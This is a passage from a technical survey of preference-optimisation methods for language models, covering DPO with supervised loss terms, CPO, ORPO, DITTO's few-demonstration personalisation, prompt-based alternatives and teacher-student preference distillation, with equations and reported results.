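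To see how much the weight matters, suppose training can only continue along the same line, with the sample losing five units of log-probability for every unit the demonstration loses. Each further unit then improves the preference loss at a rate of $0.4\,\sigma(-\Delta_\theta)$ and worsens the supervised term by $\lambda/50$. The total is lowest where the two are equal:

| $\lambda$ | Demonstration's log-probability at the lowest total loss |
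|---|---|
| 0.03 | −66.3 |
| 1 | −57.4 |
| 5 | −52.7 |
| 10 | −50 |

Along this line, the demonstration loses probability unless the weight is at least 10. Real training can move in other directions, including ones that raise the demonstration's probability and lower the sample's, and the supervised term favours those. The table shows only that a weight of 1 does not guarantee that the demonstration keeps its probability.

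Dividing the supervised loss by length also changes the effect of a given weight $\lambda$. The loss multiplies the response's total log-probability by $\lambda/|y_w|$, so the multiplier for a 500-token demonstration is a tenth of that for a 50-token one. For the 50-token demonstration, a weight of 1 without the division is equivalent to $\lambda = 50$ with it. Weights from papers that normalise differently are therefore not comparable.

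The supervised term can also reverse an earlier fall in the demonstration's probability when DPO no longer can. *3D-Properties* (2024) points out that DPO's gradient on the chosen response, here the demonstration, vanishes as the rejected response's probability approaches zero.

Papers on several later methods credit this combination to *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), which trains a model on its own solutions to problems and treats correct ones as chosen. Over several rounds, the accuracy of Llama-2-70b-chat on GSM8K rose from 55.6% to 81.6%. The whole procedure produced that gain, but an ablation on the first round showed that the supervised term was necessary. With plain DPO, the log-probability of correct solutions fell during training, especially if the model had already gone through SFT on them.

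SFT alone had the opposite problem. It raised the log-probability of incorrect solutions almost as much as that of correct ones, presumably because the two look so alike. It also gave much lower accuracy than the combined loss.

*AIPO* (2024) adds a length-normalised term of the same kind to its own repeated preference training, citing that paper and Meta's report on Llama 3. Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, likewise took the weight of 1.0 from *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* when they trained models on games such as twenty questions. Before *AIPO* added the term, its model improved even though the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both declined, which suggests that falling probabilities need not be harmful.

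### A theoretical case for imitation

Liu and colleagues arrived at the same loss from a different starting point. They worried that a reward learned from limited data would be wrong about responses unlike those in the data, and that the policy would exploit the errors. Their remedy is to choose the policy that does best under the least favourable reward that still fits the comparisons reasonably well:

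$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{ \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y) - r(x, y_0)\big] - \eta\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + L_{\text{BT}}(r) \Big\}$$

Here $y$ comes from the policy, $y_0$ comes from a fixed baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$, $L_{\text{BT}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons, and $\eta$ sets the weight on pessimism. Subtracting the baseline's reward is necessary because comparisons provide information only about differences in reward.

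If the order of the maximum and the minimum doesn't matter, the best policy for each reward has the exact form that Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO. Substituting it cancels the normalising factor $Z(x)$ and leaves

$$L_{\text{RPO}}(\theta) = L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \eta\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)\big]$$

Liu and colleagues call this regularised preference optimization (RPO). The pessimism about rewards becomes an SFT loss on the baseline's responses. They use the chosen responses as the baseline, so this is the usual SFT loss on the chosen responses.

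Their main theorem bounds how much worse the resulting policy $\hat\pi$ can be than any competing policy $\pi$. With $N$ comparisons and probability at least $1 - \delta$, the shortfall in expected true reward is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt6\,(1 + e^R)^2\,(C^2 + 1)\,\iota + 4\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big]}{4\sqrt N}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible reward and $\iota$ grows slowly with the complexity of the set of candidate rewards. The number $C$ measures how poorly the comparisons cover the responses of $\pi$ and the baseline. It has to be finite for the policy that one wants to match, but the data need not cover every possible response.

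The theorem assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and that the true reward is among the candidates and lies between 0 and $R$. It also sets $\eta$ and $\beta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt N$. A second theorem justifies swapping the maximum and the minimum if the set of rewards is compact and the objective behaves like a convex function over it. This holds for linear reward models, for example, but there is no general reason to expect it for the rewards a transformer can represent. Both theorems concern the exact optimum, which training rarely reaches.

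The first assumption fails for constructed pairs, because the demonstration is always labeled as preferred, even when the sample has a much higher reward. The bound is also loose. If rewards run from 0 to 5, $C$ and $\iota$ both equal 1, and the KL term is negligible, the bound stays above 5, the largest possible shortfall, until there are about 30 million comparisons. The theorem is best read as a reason for the form of the loss, since it can't predict how much the supervised term will help in practice.

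The benefit was modest when Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters with $\eta = 0.005$. The chosen responses kept a notably higher log-probability under RPO than under DPO. The MT-Bench score rose from 7.28 to 7.38 for one model and from 7.69 to 7.92 for the other. GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's by 56% to 44% and by 54% to 46%, but with 150 prompts each, either margin could be due to chance.

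### Contrastive preference optimization

The supervised term also helped in machine translation. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (CPO), drop the reference policy and add a supervised term with a weight of 1:

$$L_{\text{CPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\, m_\theta)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

where $m_\theta$ is again the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

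Leaving out the reference policy halves the memory and computation of the forward pass. Xu and colleagues justify this omission by proving that the first term is an upper bound, up to a constant, on the DPO loss with an ideal reference policy. But they assume that the ideal policy gives the chosen translation a probability of 1, as if each sentence had only one acceptable translation. The second term comes from a constraint that keeps the model close to the distribution of chosen translations.

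The supervised term dominates CPO's loss as written. With $\beta = 0.1$, the preference term's gradient with respect to the chosen log-probability never exceeds 0.1 in magnitude, while the supervised term's is always 1. CPO is therefore closer to SFT with an added preference term than to DPO with a small supervised correction.

Xu and colleagues trained ALMA-13B-LoRA, a translation model with 13 billion parameters, on about 22,000 pairs. For most of them, two automatic metrics scored a human reference, a GPT-4 translation and the model's own translation. The best became the chosen response and the worst the rejected one, so the human reference did not win by default. The table gives average scores on KIWI-XXL, a metric that estimates quality without a reference translation, for five languages:

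| Training | Out of English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 82.66 | 81.50 |
| SFT on chosen translations | 82.42 | 81.99 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 81.36 |
| DPO with supervised term | 84.74 | 82.42 |
| CPO | 85.74 | 82.43 |

SFT and DPO each made the model slightly worse at translating out of English, but combining them improved it by about 2 points. CPO, which also drops the reference policy, scored 3.67 points higher than DPO. Adding the supervised term accounts for 2.67 of those points, and dropping the reference policy accounts for the rest. For translation into English, CPO's lead was much smaller, and the supervised term accounts for nearly all of it.

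KIWI-XXL also helped to choose the training pairs, so some of the gain could come from the model adapting to the metric. When Xu and colleagues chose pairs with only the other metric, the KIWI-XXL score for translation out of English was still 85.43. Four bilingual raters scored English translations of 400 Chinese sentences, and the average rose from 4.86 to 5.16 out of 6. The translations did improve, though the human test covered only Chinese to English.

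The choice of rejected responses also mattered. When Xu and colleagues replaced the rejected translations with copies of the chosen ones corrupted by deleting and swapping words, the score for translation out of English fell from 85.74 to 83.13. Fluent translations with real shortcomings were more useful as rejected responses than obviously damaged text. This supports using a capable model's own samples as the rejected responses, as long as they are worse than the chosen responses.

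### Other ways to protect the chosen response

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) also does without a reference policy. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, write its loss in terms of the average probability per token, $p_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$:

$$L_{\text{ORPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{1 - p_\theta(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{1 - p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

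In ORPO, the supervised term has a weight of 1 and $\lambda$ multiplies the preference term. In the 50-token example, the preference term falls from 0.693 to 0.455 while the supervised term rises by 0.1. The total loss therefore rises if $\lambda$ is below about 0.42, so ORPO with a small $\lambda$ would penalize a change that lowers the DPO loss.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only when the chosen response is less probable than under the reference policy. The penalty goes inside the DPO gap:

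$$\Delta_\theta - \beta\lambda \max\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the penalised gap in the example is 1.5 and the loss still falls, to 0.201. With $\lambda = 5$, the gap is −0.5 and the loss rises to 0.974. A model can offset the penalty by making the rejected response even less likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that rejected responses still dominate training under DPO-Positive, which can make the model more likely to produce text unlike either response.

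A developer can also change the preference loss itself. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proposes SquaredPO, which has no supervised term. Chosen responses lost less probability with SquaredPO than with DPO throughout training, and the difference grew over time.

### When the supervised term helps or hurts

In general chat, the supervised term can lower performance. Zhao and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used a reward model to pick the best and worst as a preference pair. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares each answer with GPT-4 Turbo's, and adjusted the win rates for length. Adding a supervised term to length-normalised DPO lowered the win rate from 44.3% to 39.9% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and from 61.4% to 60.4% with Llama-3-70B as the judge.

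Zhao and colleagues also compared complete methods after one epoch. DPO reached 38.0%, CPO 31.9%, and ORPO 22.9%, no better than the model before training. CPO and ORPO differ from DPO in more than the supervised term, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the ablation.

A smaller weight may avoid the harm. Yuan and colleagues tried five weights between 0.01 and 0.5 with DPO and got the best AlpacaEval 2 result at 0.03. When training began, the supervised term was about as large as the DPO loss at a weight of 0.5, so it was only about 6% as large at 0.03. In the example above, a per-token weight of 0.03 would let the demonstration lose a lot of probability. The best weight for chat therefore seems to allow some displacement.

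The quality of the chosen responses may explain the mixed results. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, many came from GPT-4 or a human translator, so imitating them could teach the model something new, whereas in Zhao and colleagues' experiment they were the model's own best answers. But this can't be the whole explanation, because *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* also used the model's own responses and needed the supervised term.

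The difference may depend on whether responses similar to the chosen one are also good. A chat question has many good answers, so when one becomes less likely, the probability can easily shift to another. But a small change to a correct solution often makes it wrong, and a small change to a refusal can turn it into compliance. If this explanation is right, the supervised loss is most useful for demonstrations whose exact content matters, such as code or a calculation, and less useful when a developer would accept many different replies. No experiment described here isolated this factor.

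Even a loss that keeps the chosen responses likely may not protect a model's other abilities. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studied length-normalised DPO with a supervised term and found that the term largely prevented a lasting fall in the chosen responses' log-probability, although there was a temporary dip. The model still got worse at some tasks. The paper did not test whether displacement would have occurred without the term. It also cites a study by Li (2026) in which none of 20 DPO variants beat plain DPO after a Bonferroni correction, which demands stronger evidence when a study makes many comparisons. Such a strict test can miss small improvements, but the result is a reason to doubt that any one of these losses will be generally better.

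## Can a handful of demonstrations align a model to one person?

Chen and colleagues trained SPIN on 50,000 demonstrations, but someone who wants a model to write emails in their own voice may have only five. DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization), by Shaikh and colleagues, is meant for this situation. Users can write the demonstrations from scratch, pick them from old messages or edit a model's draft.

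### How DITTO works

DITTO starts from a model that already follows instructions, which in the experiments was Mistral 7B Instruct. With the settings that Shaikh and colleagues used, training has four steps:

1. Run SFT on the demonstrations, but stop once the training loss has fallen to about 1, before the model has memorised them. The result is both the first policy, $\pi_0$, and the reference policy for the rest of training.
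2. Sample ten responses from the current model to each demonstration's prompt.
3. Take ten DPO steps on batches of about 24 preference pairs.
4. Go back to step 2 with the updated model, and stop after 40 DPO steps in total.

The pairs come from a ranking. If $S_t$ is the set of samples from checkpoint $t$, the ranking is

$$\text{demonstrations} \succ S_t \succ S_{t-1} \succ \cdots \succ S_0$$

The method ranks demonstrations above all model samples, and samples from later checkpoints above samples from earlier ones. In each batch, 70% of the pairs compare a demonstration with a sample from the current model, 20% (called replay pairs) compare a demonstration with a sample from an earlier checkpoint, and 10% compare samples from two different checkpoints. Without the checkpoint pairs, every pair would push probability towards the same few demonstrations and away from the model's own samples,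 which encourages memorisation.

The table counts the distinct pairs available in each round of sampling for seven demonstrations with one prompt each.

| Round | Demonstration over current sample | Demonstration over earlier sample | Later sample over earlier sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 70 | 70 | 700 |
| 3 | 70 | 140 | 2,100 |
| 4 | 70 | 210 | 4,200 |

By the last round there are 4,480 pairs, but only 280 contain one of the seven demonstrations. The 40 steps draw about 960 pairs in total, so each demonstration is the chosen response more than 120 times.

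Shaikh and colleagues' definition of the demonstrator implies only that demonstrations rank above model samples on average. The rest of the ranking assumes that each checkpoint improves on the last. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees this, though they found that models tended to improve. In one of their tests, the win rate was 3.4% lower after the second round than after the first, so the ranking put those two checkpoints in the wrong order on average.

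### Twenty authors, seven texts each

Shaikh and colleagues took ten authors from CMCC, a collection of student writing, and ten from CCAT, a collection of news articles. They trained a separate model for each author on seven of that author's texts. GPT-4 then compared two generated texts with a real one by the author and picked the closer match. One alternative they tested, few-shot prompting, puts the seven texts in the prompt without any training. Each method's win rate is an average over comparisons with the other methods.

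| Method | Student writing | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no examples | 27.33% | 18.06% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 31.89% | 19.35% |
| Mistral, few-shot | 46.89% | 40.37% |
| SPIN | 51.56% | 62.13% |
| SFT | 56.78% | 73.89% |
| GPT-4, few-shot | 63.89% | 53.70% |
| DITTO | 71.67% | 82.50% |

DITTO's win rate was higher than SFT's by 14.9 points on student writing and 8.6 points on news. Its lead over SPIN was about 20 points on both, though the paper's text also gives this lead as 9.3 points, which its table does not support. SPIN did worse than SFT on both collections, so labelling demonstrations as preferred can't by itself explain DITTO's success.

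On student writing, SFT's results ranged from 18% for one author to 86% for another, while DITTO's ranged only from 58% to 82%. Excluding SFT's two worst authors would shrink DITTO's lead over SFT to about 8.5 points, so part of DITTO's advantage is that it rarely fails badly. DITTO's lead over few-shot GPT-4 on student writing was not statistically significant.

The judge, GPT-4, was right 81.79% of the time when it had to tell an author's real text from another student's. Random mistakes pull win rates towards 50%, which would make DITTO's lead look smaller than it is. A consistent bias is more worrying because averaging doesn't remove it. Language models tend to rate their own writing higher, but here that would help the GPT-4 baselines, not DITTO.

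### What sixteen users preferred

The user study replaces the automatic judge with human participants. Shaikh and colleagues recruited 16 people on Twitter, many of them doctoral students who knew how to prompt a language model. Each participant chose four email tasks, two for demonstrations and two for testing. They wrote two demonstrations for each of the first two tasks, with the option of editing a GPT-4 draft. They also wrote and refined their own GPT-4 prompts as a further baseline. They then compared the outputs without knowing which method had produced them.

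| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 27.3% |
| GPT-4, participant's own prompt | 46.9% |
| GPT-4, few-shot | 51.6% |
| SFT | 55.5% |
| DITTO | 68.8% |

DITTO's lead over each of the other methods was statistically significant. This is the best evidence for DITTO, because the people judging the emails were the ones whose taste the model was supposed to match. But the study was small. Each method took part in 128 comparisons. DITTO won 88 of its 128, and faced SFT in only 32 of them. Each method produced only one email per test task, so one unusually good or bad email could affect several judgements.

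### Which parts of DITTO matter

Shaikh and colleagues removed or changed one part of the algorithm at a time and measured win rates on the student writing:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full DITTO | 70.1% |
| No pairs between checkpoints | 68.1% |
| No replay pairs | 63.6% |
| All samples drawn at the start | 57.3% |
| Reference policy updated each round | 45.8% |

Pairs of samples from different checkpoints, whose labels are the least certain, add only 2 points to the win rate. Drawing new samples during training matters much more. When all the samples came from the start of training, the win rate was close to the 56.78% SFT reached in the main experiment, although the two tests may not have used the same opponents.

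Updating the reference policy, as SPIN does, hurt performance the most. Shaikh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which could result from how DPO weights pairs. A new reference policy resets every implicit reward to zero, so pairs the model had already learned to order correctly regain their full weight, and training pushes the model towards the same seven texts again. With a fixed reference policy, the weight on those pairs stays low.

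Four rounds gave a win rate 31.5% higher, in relative terms, than one round, but performance fell after more than six. Ten samples per demonstration gave a 21% higher win rate than two, and further samples added little. Adding demonstrations helped less than one might expect. Three raised the win rate by 11.9% over a single demonstration, and seven raised it by 15.4%.

DITTO also depends on what the model can already do. When Shaikh and colleagues applied SFT to the version of Mistral without instruction training, it won only 10.4% of comparisons with DITTO, and few-shot prompting of that model won 9.4%. A few emails can adjust how a model carries out requests, but they are too few to teach it to follow them at all.

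### Four demonstrations against 500 comparisons

Shaikh and colleagues compared demonstrations with ordinary preference data. One of them wrote four short emails and labelled 500 pairs of model samples. The team trained one model on the emails with DITTO and others on up to 500 of the comparisons with DPO.

Using 500 comparisons brought no improvement relative to DITTO when both responses in each pair came from the original Mistral model. The comparisons did help when the responses came from a model first trained with SFT on the four emails, but 500 were still too few to match DITTO.

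One of the emails, which invites colleagues to "get some EYE SCREAM this weekend", suggests why. Mistral would almost never write that, so choosing between two of its samples gives the user no chance to show a preference for that style. A demonstration does, because it can include text that the model would not have produced.

This test covered one person with an unusually distinctive voice, and each win rate is based on 20 pairs of outputs. Someone whose taste is closer to the model's default style might get more from comparisons. Counting items also overstates how much effort demonstrations save, because labelling a pair is quicker than writing an email. But at ten seconds each, 500 comparisons would take about 83 minutes, which is probably still longer than writing four short emails.

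### Costs, forgetting and the choice of demonstrations

Training on seven demonstrations took longer with DITTO (15 minutes) than with SFT (2 minutes), mostly because DITTO has to generate samples. Every user also needs their own adapter, a small set of extra weights that the developer trains while leaving the original model unchanged.

The adapted models lost some general ability. When asked to write a program, they often replied that they had no idea how to write code. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, a model adapted to one author solved 13% on the first attempt, down from 31% before training. Shaikh and colleagues restored the score to 31% by using the original model to determine, for each request, whether to switch the adapter on. But telling a programming problem from an email is easy, and they did not test the switch on requests closer to the demonstrations, such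 as a formal report for someone whose examples were all casual.

The choice of demonstrations may matter too. A language model rated how well each author's texts fitted together, and the ratings correlated at 0.42 with DITTO's improvement over few-shot prompting. With at most 20 authors, this correlation could be due to chance. If it is real, a user with several styles might do better with a separate adapter for each, as Shaikh and colleagues suggest.

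### Describing the difference in words

A developer can also use a demonstration and a model sample without training on them. A language model describes how the two differ, and the developer adds the description to later prompts. The user can read and correct this description, unlike an adapter's weights.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) introduced CIPHER, an early method that infers a user's preferences from their edits to a draft. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to texts the user wrote independently. Its method, PROSE, writes a draft, compares it with the user's text, revises its description of the user's preferences and tries again, up to five times. It then splits the description into separate preferences and drops any that the user's other texts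 don't support.

They tested PROSE on GPT-4o playing users with set preferences, such as writing in the style of a tweet. A language model scored the results from −2, for text that clearly contradicts the preferences, to 2, for text that clearly shows them. These are averages over four writing models:

| Information in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| None | −1.00 |
| CIPHER's description | 0.14 |
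| PROSE's description | 1.07 |
| The user's past texts | 1.37 |
| PROSE's description and the past texts | 1.49 |
| The true preferences | 1.83 |

The past texts were more useful than a description of them, and combining the two worked best. In a blind test with 16 people, the combination beat the past texts alone in 69.4% of comparisons. Using a simpler version of PROSE, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also found that showing the language model its own draft beside the user's text, instead of the user's text alone, raised the score from 0.65 to 0.76. Most of the benefit still came from the demonstration. All these scores probably overstate how well written descriptions work, because the simulated users' preferences were originally short phrases, and a real person's style may not reduce to a list.

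Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted DITTO into a prompting method in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*. Cho also co-wrote the DITTO paper. The method, TICL, starts with a few-shot prompt. The model writes its own answer to one of the demonstration prompts, compares it with the author's text and explains what it got wrong. The answer then goes into the prompt as a bad example, along with the explanation.

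Unlike DITTO, TICL doesn't always treat the demonstration as better than the model's own answer. If the model rates its answer as good a match as the author's text, TICL leaves that answer out. The explanations mattered more than the bad examples. With GPT-4o on student writing, TICL's outputs beat the author's real text in 31% of comparisons. Removing the explanations lowered that to 23.5%, and removing the bad examples too lowered it to 21%.

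Later work has mostly continued to personalise models through text. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) calls inferred descriptions the main approach to personalising writing assistants. *Learning What to Keep* (2026) adds rules learned from feedback to a prompt that contains five of the user's past texts. *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (2026) has a model revise its draft to fit a structured profile of the author's style.

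### Learning from edits

An edited draft makes a more trustworthy pair than an independent demonstration and a sample. The user has read the draft and changed it, so the label "edit over draft" records something close to a real choice. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, give conditions under which such pairs follow the Bradley-Terry model. Let $q(y' \mid x, y)$ be the probability that a user edits response $y$ into $y'$, and let $\pi^*$ be the ideal policy. They assume

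$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

In words: if the ideal policy is three times as likely to write $y'$ as $y$, users are three times as likely to edit $y$ into $y'$ as the reverse. Suppose also that drafts come from the reference policy and that $\pi^*$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{-c/\beta}$, where $c(x, y)$ is the average amount of editing a response needs. Then, given that two responses form a pair, the probability that $y'$ is the edited one is

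$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{c(x, y) - c(x, y')}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $-c/\beta$ as the reward. The assumption allows some edits that make a response worse, but the more harm they do, the rarer they must be.

People often fix only part of a draft. This should hurt SFT more than DPO, because SFT copies the half-improved text while DPO learns the direction of the change. Misra and colleagues tested this using a language model to simulate the user. A "strong" user applied all its preferences when editing, and a "weak" user applied only some. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 edited emails or 20,000 edited summaries, then measured how much a strong user edited the model's new drafts, so lower numbers are better.

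| Training | Emails, strong | Emails, weak | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| SFT on edits | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| DPO, edit over draft | 0.34 | 0.34 | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both losses | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

DPO did better than SFT on both tasks when the editors were weak, as the theory predicts. The results were mixed with strong editors, and on summaries DPO was worse than no training. DPO and the combined loss tended to produce models that repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, so Misra and colleagues cut off the repetition before scoring. Their datasets are more than a thousand times larger than DITTO's, so the results apply to a company with logs from many sessions, not to one person with a few emails.

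Edits have a further weakness as demonstrations, because whatever the user leaves alone still sounds like the model. In DITTO's user study, participants changed a little under half of the GPT-4 draft on average. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) studied people editing a language model's drafts to suit their own style. The model had each participant's notes beforehand, yet its drafts for the same participant were no more alike in style than its drafts for different people. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had simulated users write their texts from scratch because they found that a draft influenced what the user wrote. A user who wants DITTO to learn their voice would therefore probably do better to write from scratch too.

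### Have stronger models closed the gap?

DITTO's authors compared it with few-shot GPT-4. Cho and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same two collections with newer models, and with GPT-4o as the judge. They compared each method with DITTO on Mistral 7B and with the author's real text:

| Method | Beats DITTO, student writing | Beats DITTO, news | Beats author, student writing | Beats author, news |
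|---|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | – | – | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 42.5% | 76.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o, TICL | 53.0% | 82.5% | 31.0% | 28.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, few-shot | 74.0% | 86.5% | 43.5% | 53.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, TICL | 79.5% | 91.5% | 54.5% | 57.0% |

By this measure, a stronger model with seven texts in its prompt had overtaken DITTO by early 2025. The news results are less reliable, because Claude 3 Sonnet beat DITTO 54% of the time without seeing any of the author's work, and Cho and colleagues suspect that some of the articles were in its training data. They also selected the authors whom their judge could identify most reliably, so the scores may not hold for people with a less consistent style.

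The comparison tests DITTO on Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, and prompting on much larger models, so it can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model. On Mistral, few-shot prompting trailed DITTO by 25 to 42 points in the original study. TICL also worked poorly on Mistral because the model kept imitating the bad examples. For someone who needs a small model, perhaps to keep private emails on their own computer, training is still the better-supported choice.

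A model can also beat DITTO without sounding like the person. In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026) gives reasons to doubt a language model's judgment of whether text matches its author's style, so Claude's scores above 50% may not show that it matched the real authors. Sawant prompted Qwen 3, a 32-billion-parameter model, to imitate 50 bloggers. A language-model judge found an average of 54% of each author's typical traits in text written from a description of their style, but only 43% in the author's own posts. The imitations scored higher because the judge and the descriptions both relied on a language model's idea of what was distinctive.

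Sawant also used LUAR, a network trained to recognise when two texts have the same author. Two sets of posts by one blogger had an average similarity of 0.756, compared with 0.626 for posts by different bloggers. Text from Qwen scored 0.484 with no information about the author and 0.508 with five of the author's posts in the prompt. By this measure, the imitations were less like their target than a random blogger was, though they were slightly closer to their own target than to other authors. LUAR's scores may mostly reflect general signs of machine writing, which a user might not notice or mind.

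How well prompting works also depends on the kind of text. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well six models could imitate more than 400 ordinary writers, given five examples from each. A classifier classed GPT-4o's imitation and the original as having the same author in 96% of cases for emails but only 19% for blog posts. For emails, though, GPT-4o already reached 85% without any examples. Going from two examples to ten made little difference. Choosing examples on the same topic as the new text made imitation worse, and for emails it roughly halved how often a second classifier ranked the true author in its top five. So if DITTO does benefit from demonstrations that fit together, they should perhaps match in style rather than subject.

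The clearest evidence that training can do what prompting can't comes from literary writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had language models and writers with graduate training imitate well-known authors. Trained writers judged the excerpts without knowing their source. They chose the prompted models' excerpts as closer to the author's style about 29% of the time, but chose GPT-4o's excerpts 74% of the time after it was fine-tuned on an author's complete works (percentages converted from the paper's odds ratios). General readers showed no preference on style when the models were only prompted, so a study with untrained judges could easily have missed the prompted models' weakness in imitating style.

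This was ordinary supervised training without rejected samples, so constructed pairs are unnecessary when there is enough text. But an author's complete works contain far more text than a handful of emails. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens as prompting, so its advantage could come as much from the extra text as from the training.

The newest models in these tests date from spring 2025, and prompting may work better with later ones. Comparing DITTO with few-shot prompting on the same large model, with the same few texts, would show whether the constructed pairs still add anything, but none of the studies did this.

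## What changes when the preferred responses come from a stronger model?

A strong model can write demonstrations for as many prompts as a developer can pay for. SPIN's main experiment already used such demonstrations, from OpenAI's models. *Preference distillation* does so deliberately, usually in two stages:

1. Fine-tune the student on the teacher's responses. This is ordinary SFT, which the distillation literature calls sequence-level knowledge distillation.
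2. Pair each teacher response with one from the student and run DPO with the teacher's as the chosen response. The fine-tuned student is both the starting policy and the reference policy.

*daDPO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) credits this recipe to Zephyr, the Hugging Face model whose SFT checkpoint was SPIN's starting point. But in Zephyr's preference stage, several other models answered each prompt, and GPT-4's ratings determined which answer was chosen. A weaker model's answer could therefore win if GPT-4 rated it higher, whereas in a teacher-over-student pair the teacher's answer always wins, without a judge comparing the two.

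### Using the teacher's probabilities

If the teacher's weights are open, the developer can compute how probable the teacher finds any response, including the student's. Zhang and colleagues use this in distribution-aware DPO (daDPO), which adds a second KL penalty to the usual objective:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta_1 D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta_2 D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T)$$

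where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. The best policy is now a weighted geometric average of reference and teacher, scaled by the exponentiated reward. Solving for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO, gives the loss

$$L_{\text{daDPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta_1 (m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}}) + \beta_2 (m_\theta - m_T)\big)\Big]$$

Here $m$ is again the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, under the policy, the reference or the teacher. With $\beta_2 = 0$, this is DPO.

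The extra term changes how much each pair counts. Suppose $\beta_2 = 0.1$ and the student initially assigns both responses the same probability. If the teacher's log-probability is 20 higher for its own response, the gap starts at −2 and the pair gets a weight of 0.88, instead of DPO's 0.5. If the teacher's log-probability is 20 higher for the student's response, the weight is 0.12. The loss therefore gives the preference label less weight when the teacher assigns a relatively high probability to the student's response. The correction is rough, because length also affects these probabilities.

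Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with Qwen2.5-7B as its teacher, using about 50,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. The AlpacaEval score is the share of answers that a GPT-4 model prefers to those of an older OpenAI model. The last column shows wins minus losses against the teacher on 300 new prompts from the same source as the training data.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Net wins against teacher |
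|---|---|---|---|
| Original student | 5.28 | 65.5% | −61.7% |
| After SFT | 5.36 | 74.4% | −7.3% |
| After SFT and DPO | 5.97 | 78.9% | 0.7% |
| After SFT and daDPO | 6.10 | 81.5% | 14.0% |
| Teacher | 7.42 | 93.1% | – |

On MT-Bench, adding a preference stage helped more than adding the teacher's probabilities to that stage. The student's net wins of 14% are weak evidence that it is better than the teacher, which is far ahead on the other two tests. The student may have learned to produce what the judge rates highly on this type of prompt.

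Dropping the student's reference policy and keeping only the teacher's ($\beta_1 = 0$) was less reliable. It beat DPO for a Vicuna-7B student with 20% of its parameters removed, but did slightly worse on two of three tests when half were removed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the greater distance between student and teacher.

### Rejecting the student's original answers

Developers can't compute these probabilities for a teacher that they reach only through an API. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, use the teacher's text alone. They sample one answer per prompt from the student before any training, fine-tune the student briefly on the teacher's answers, and then minimise

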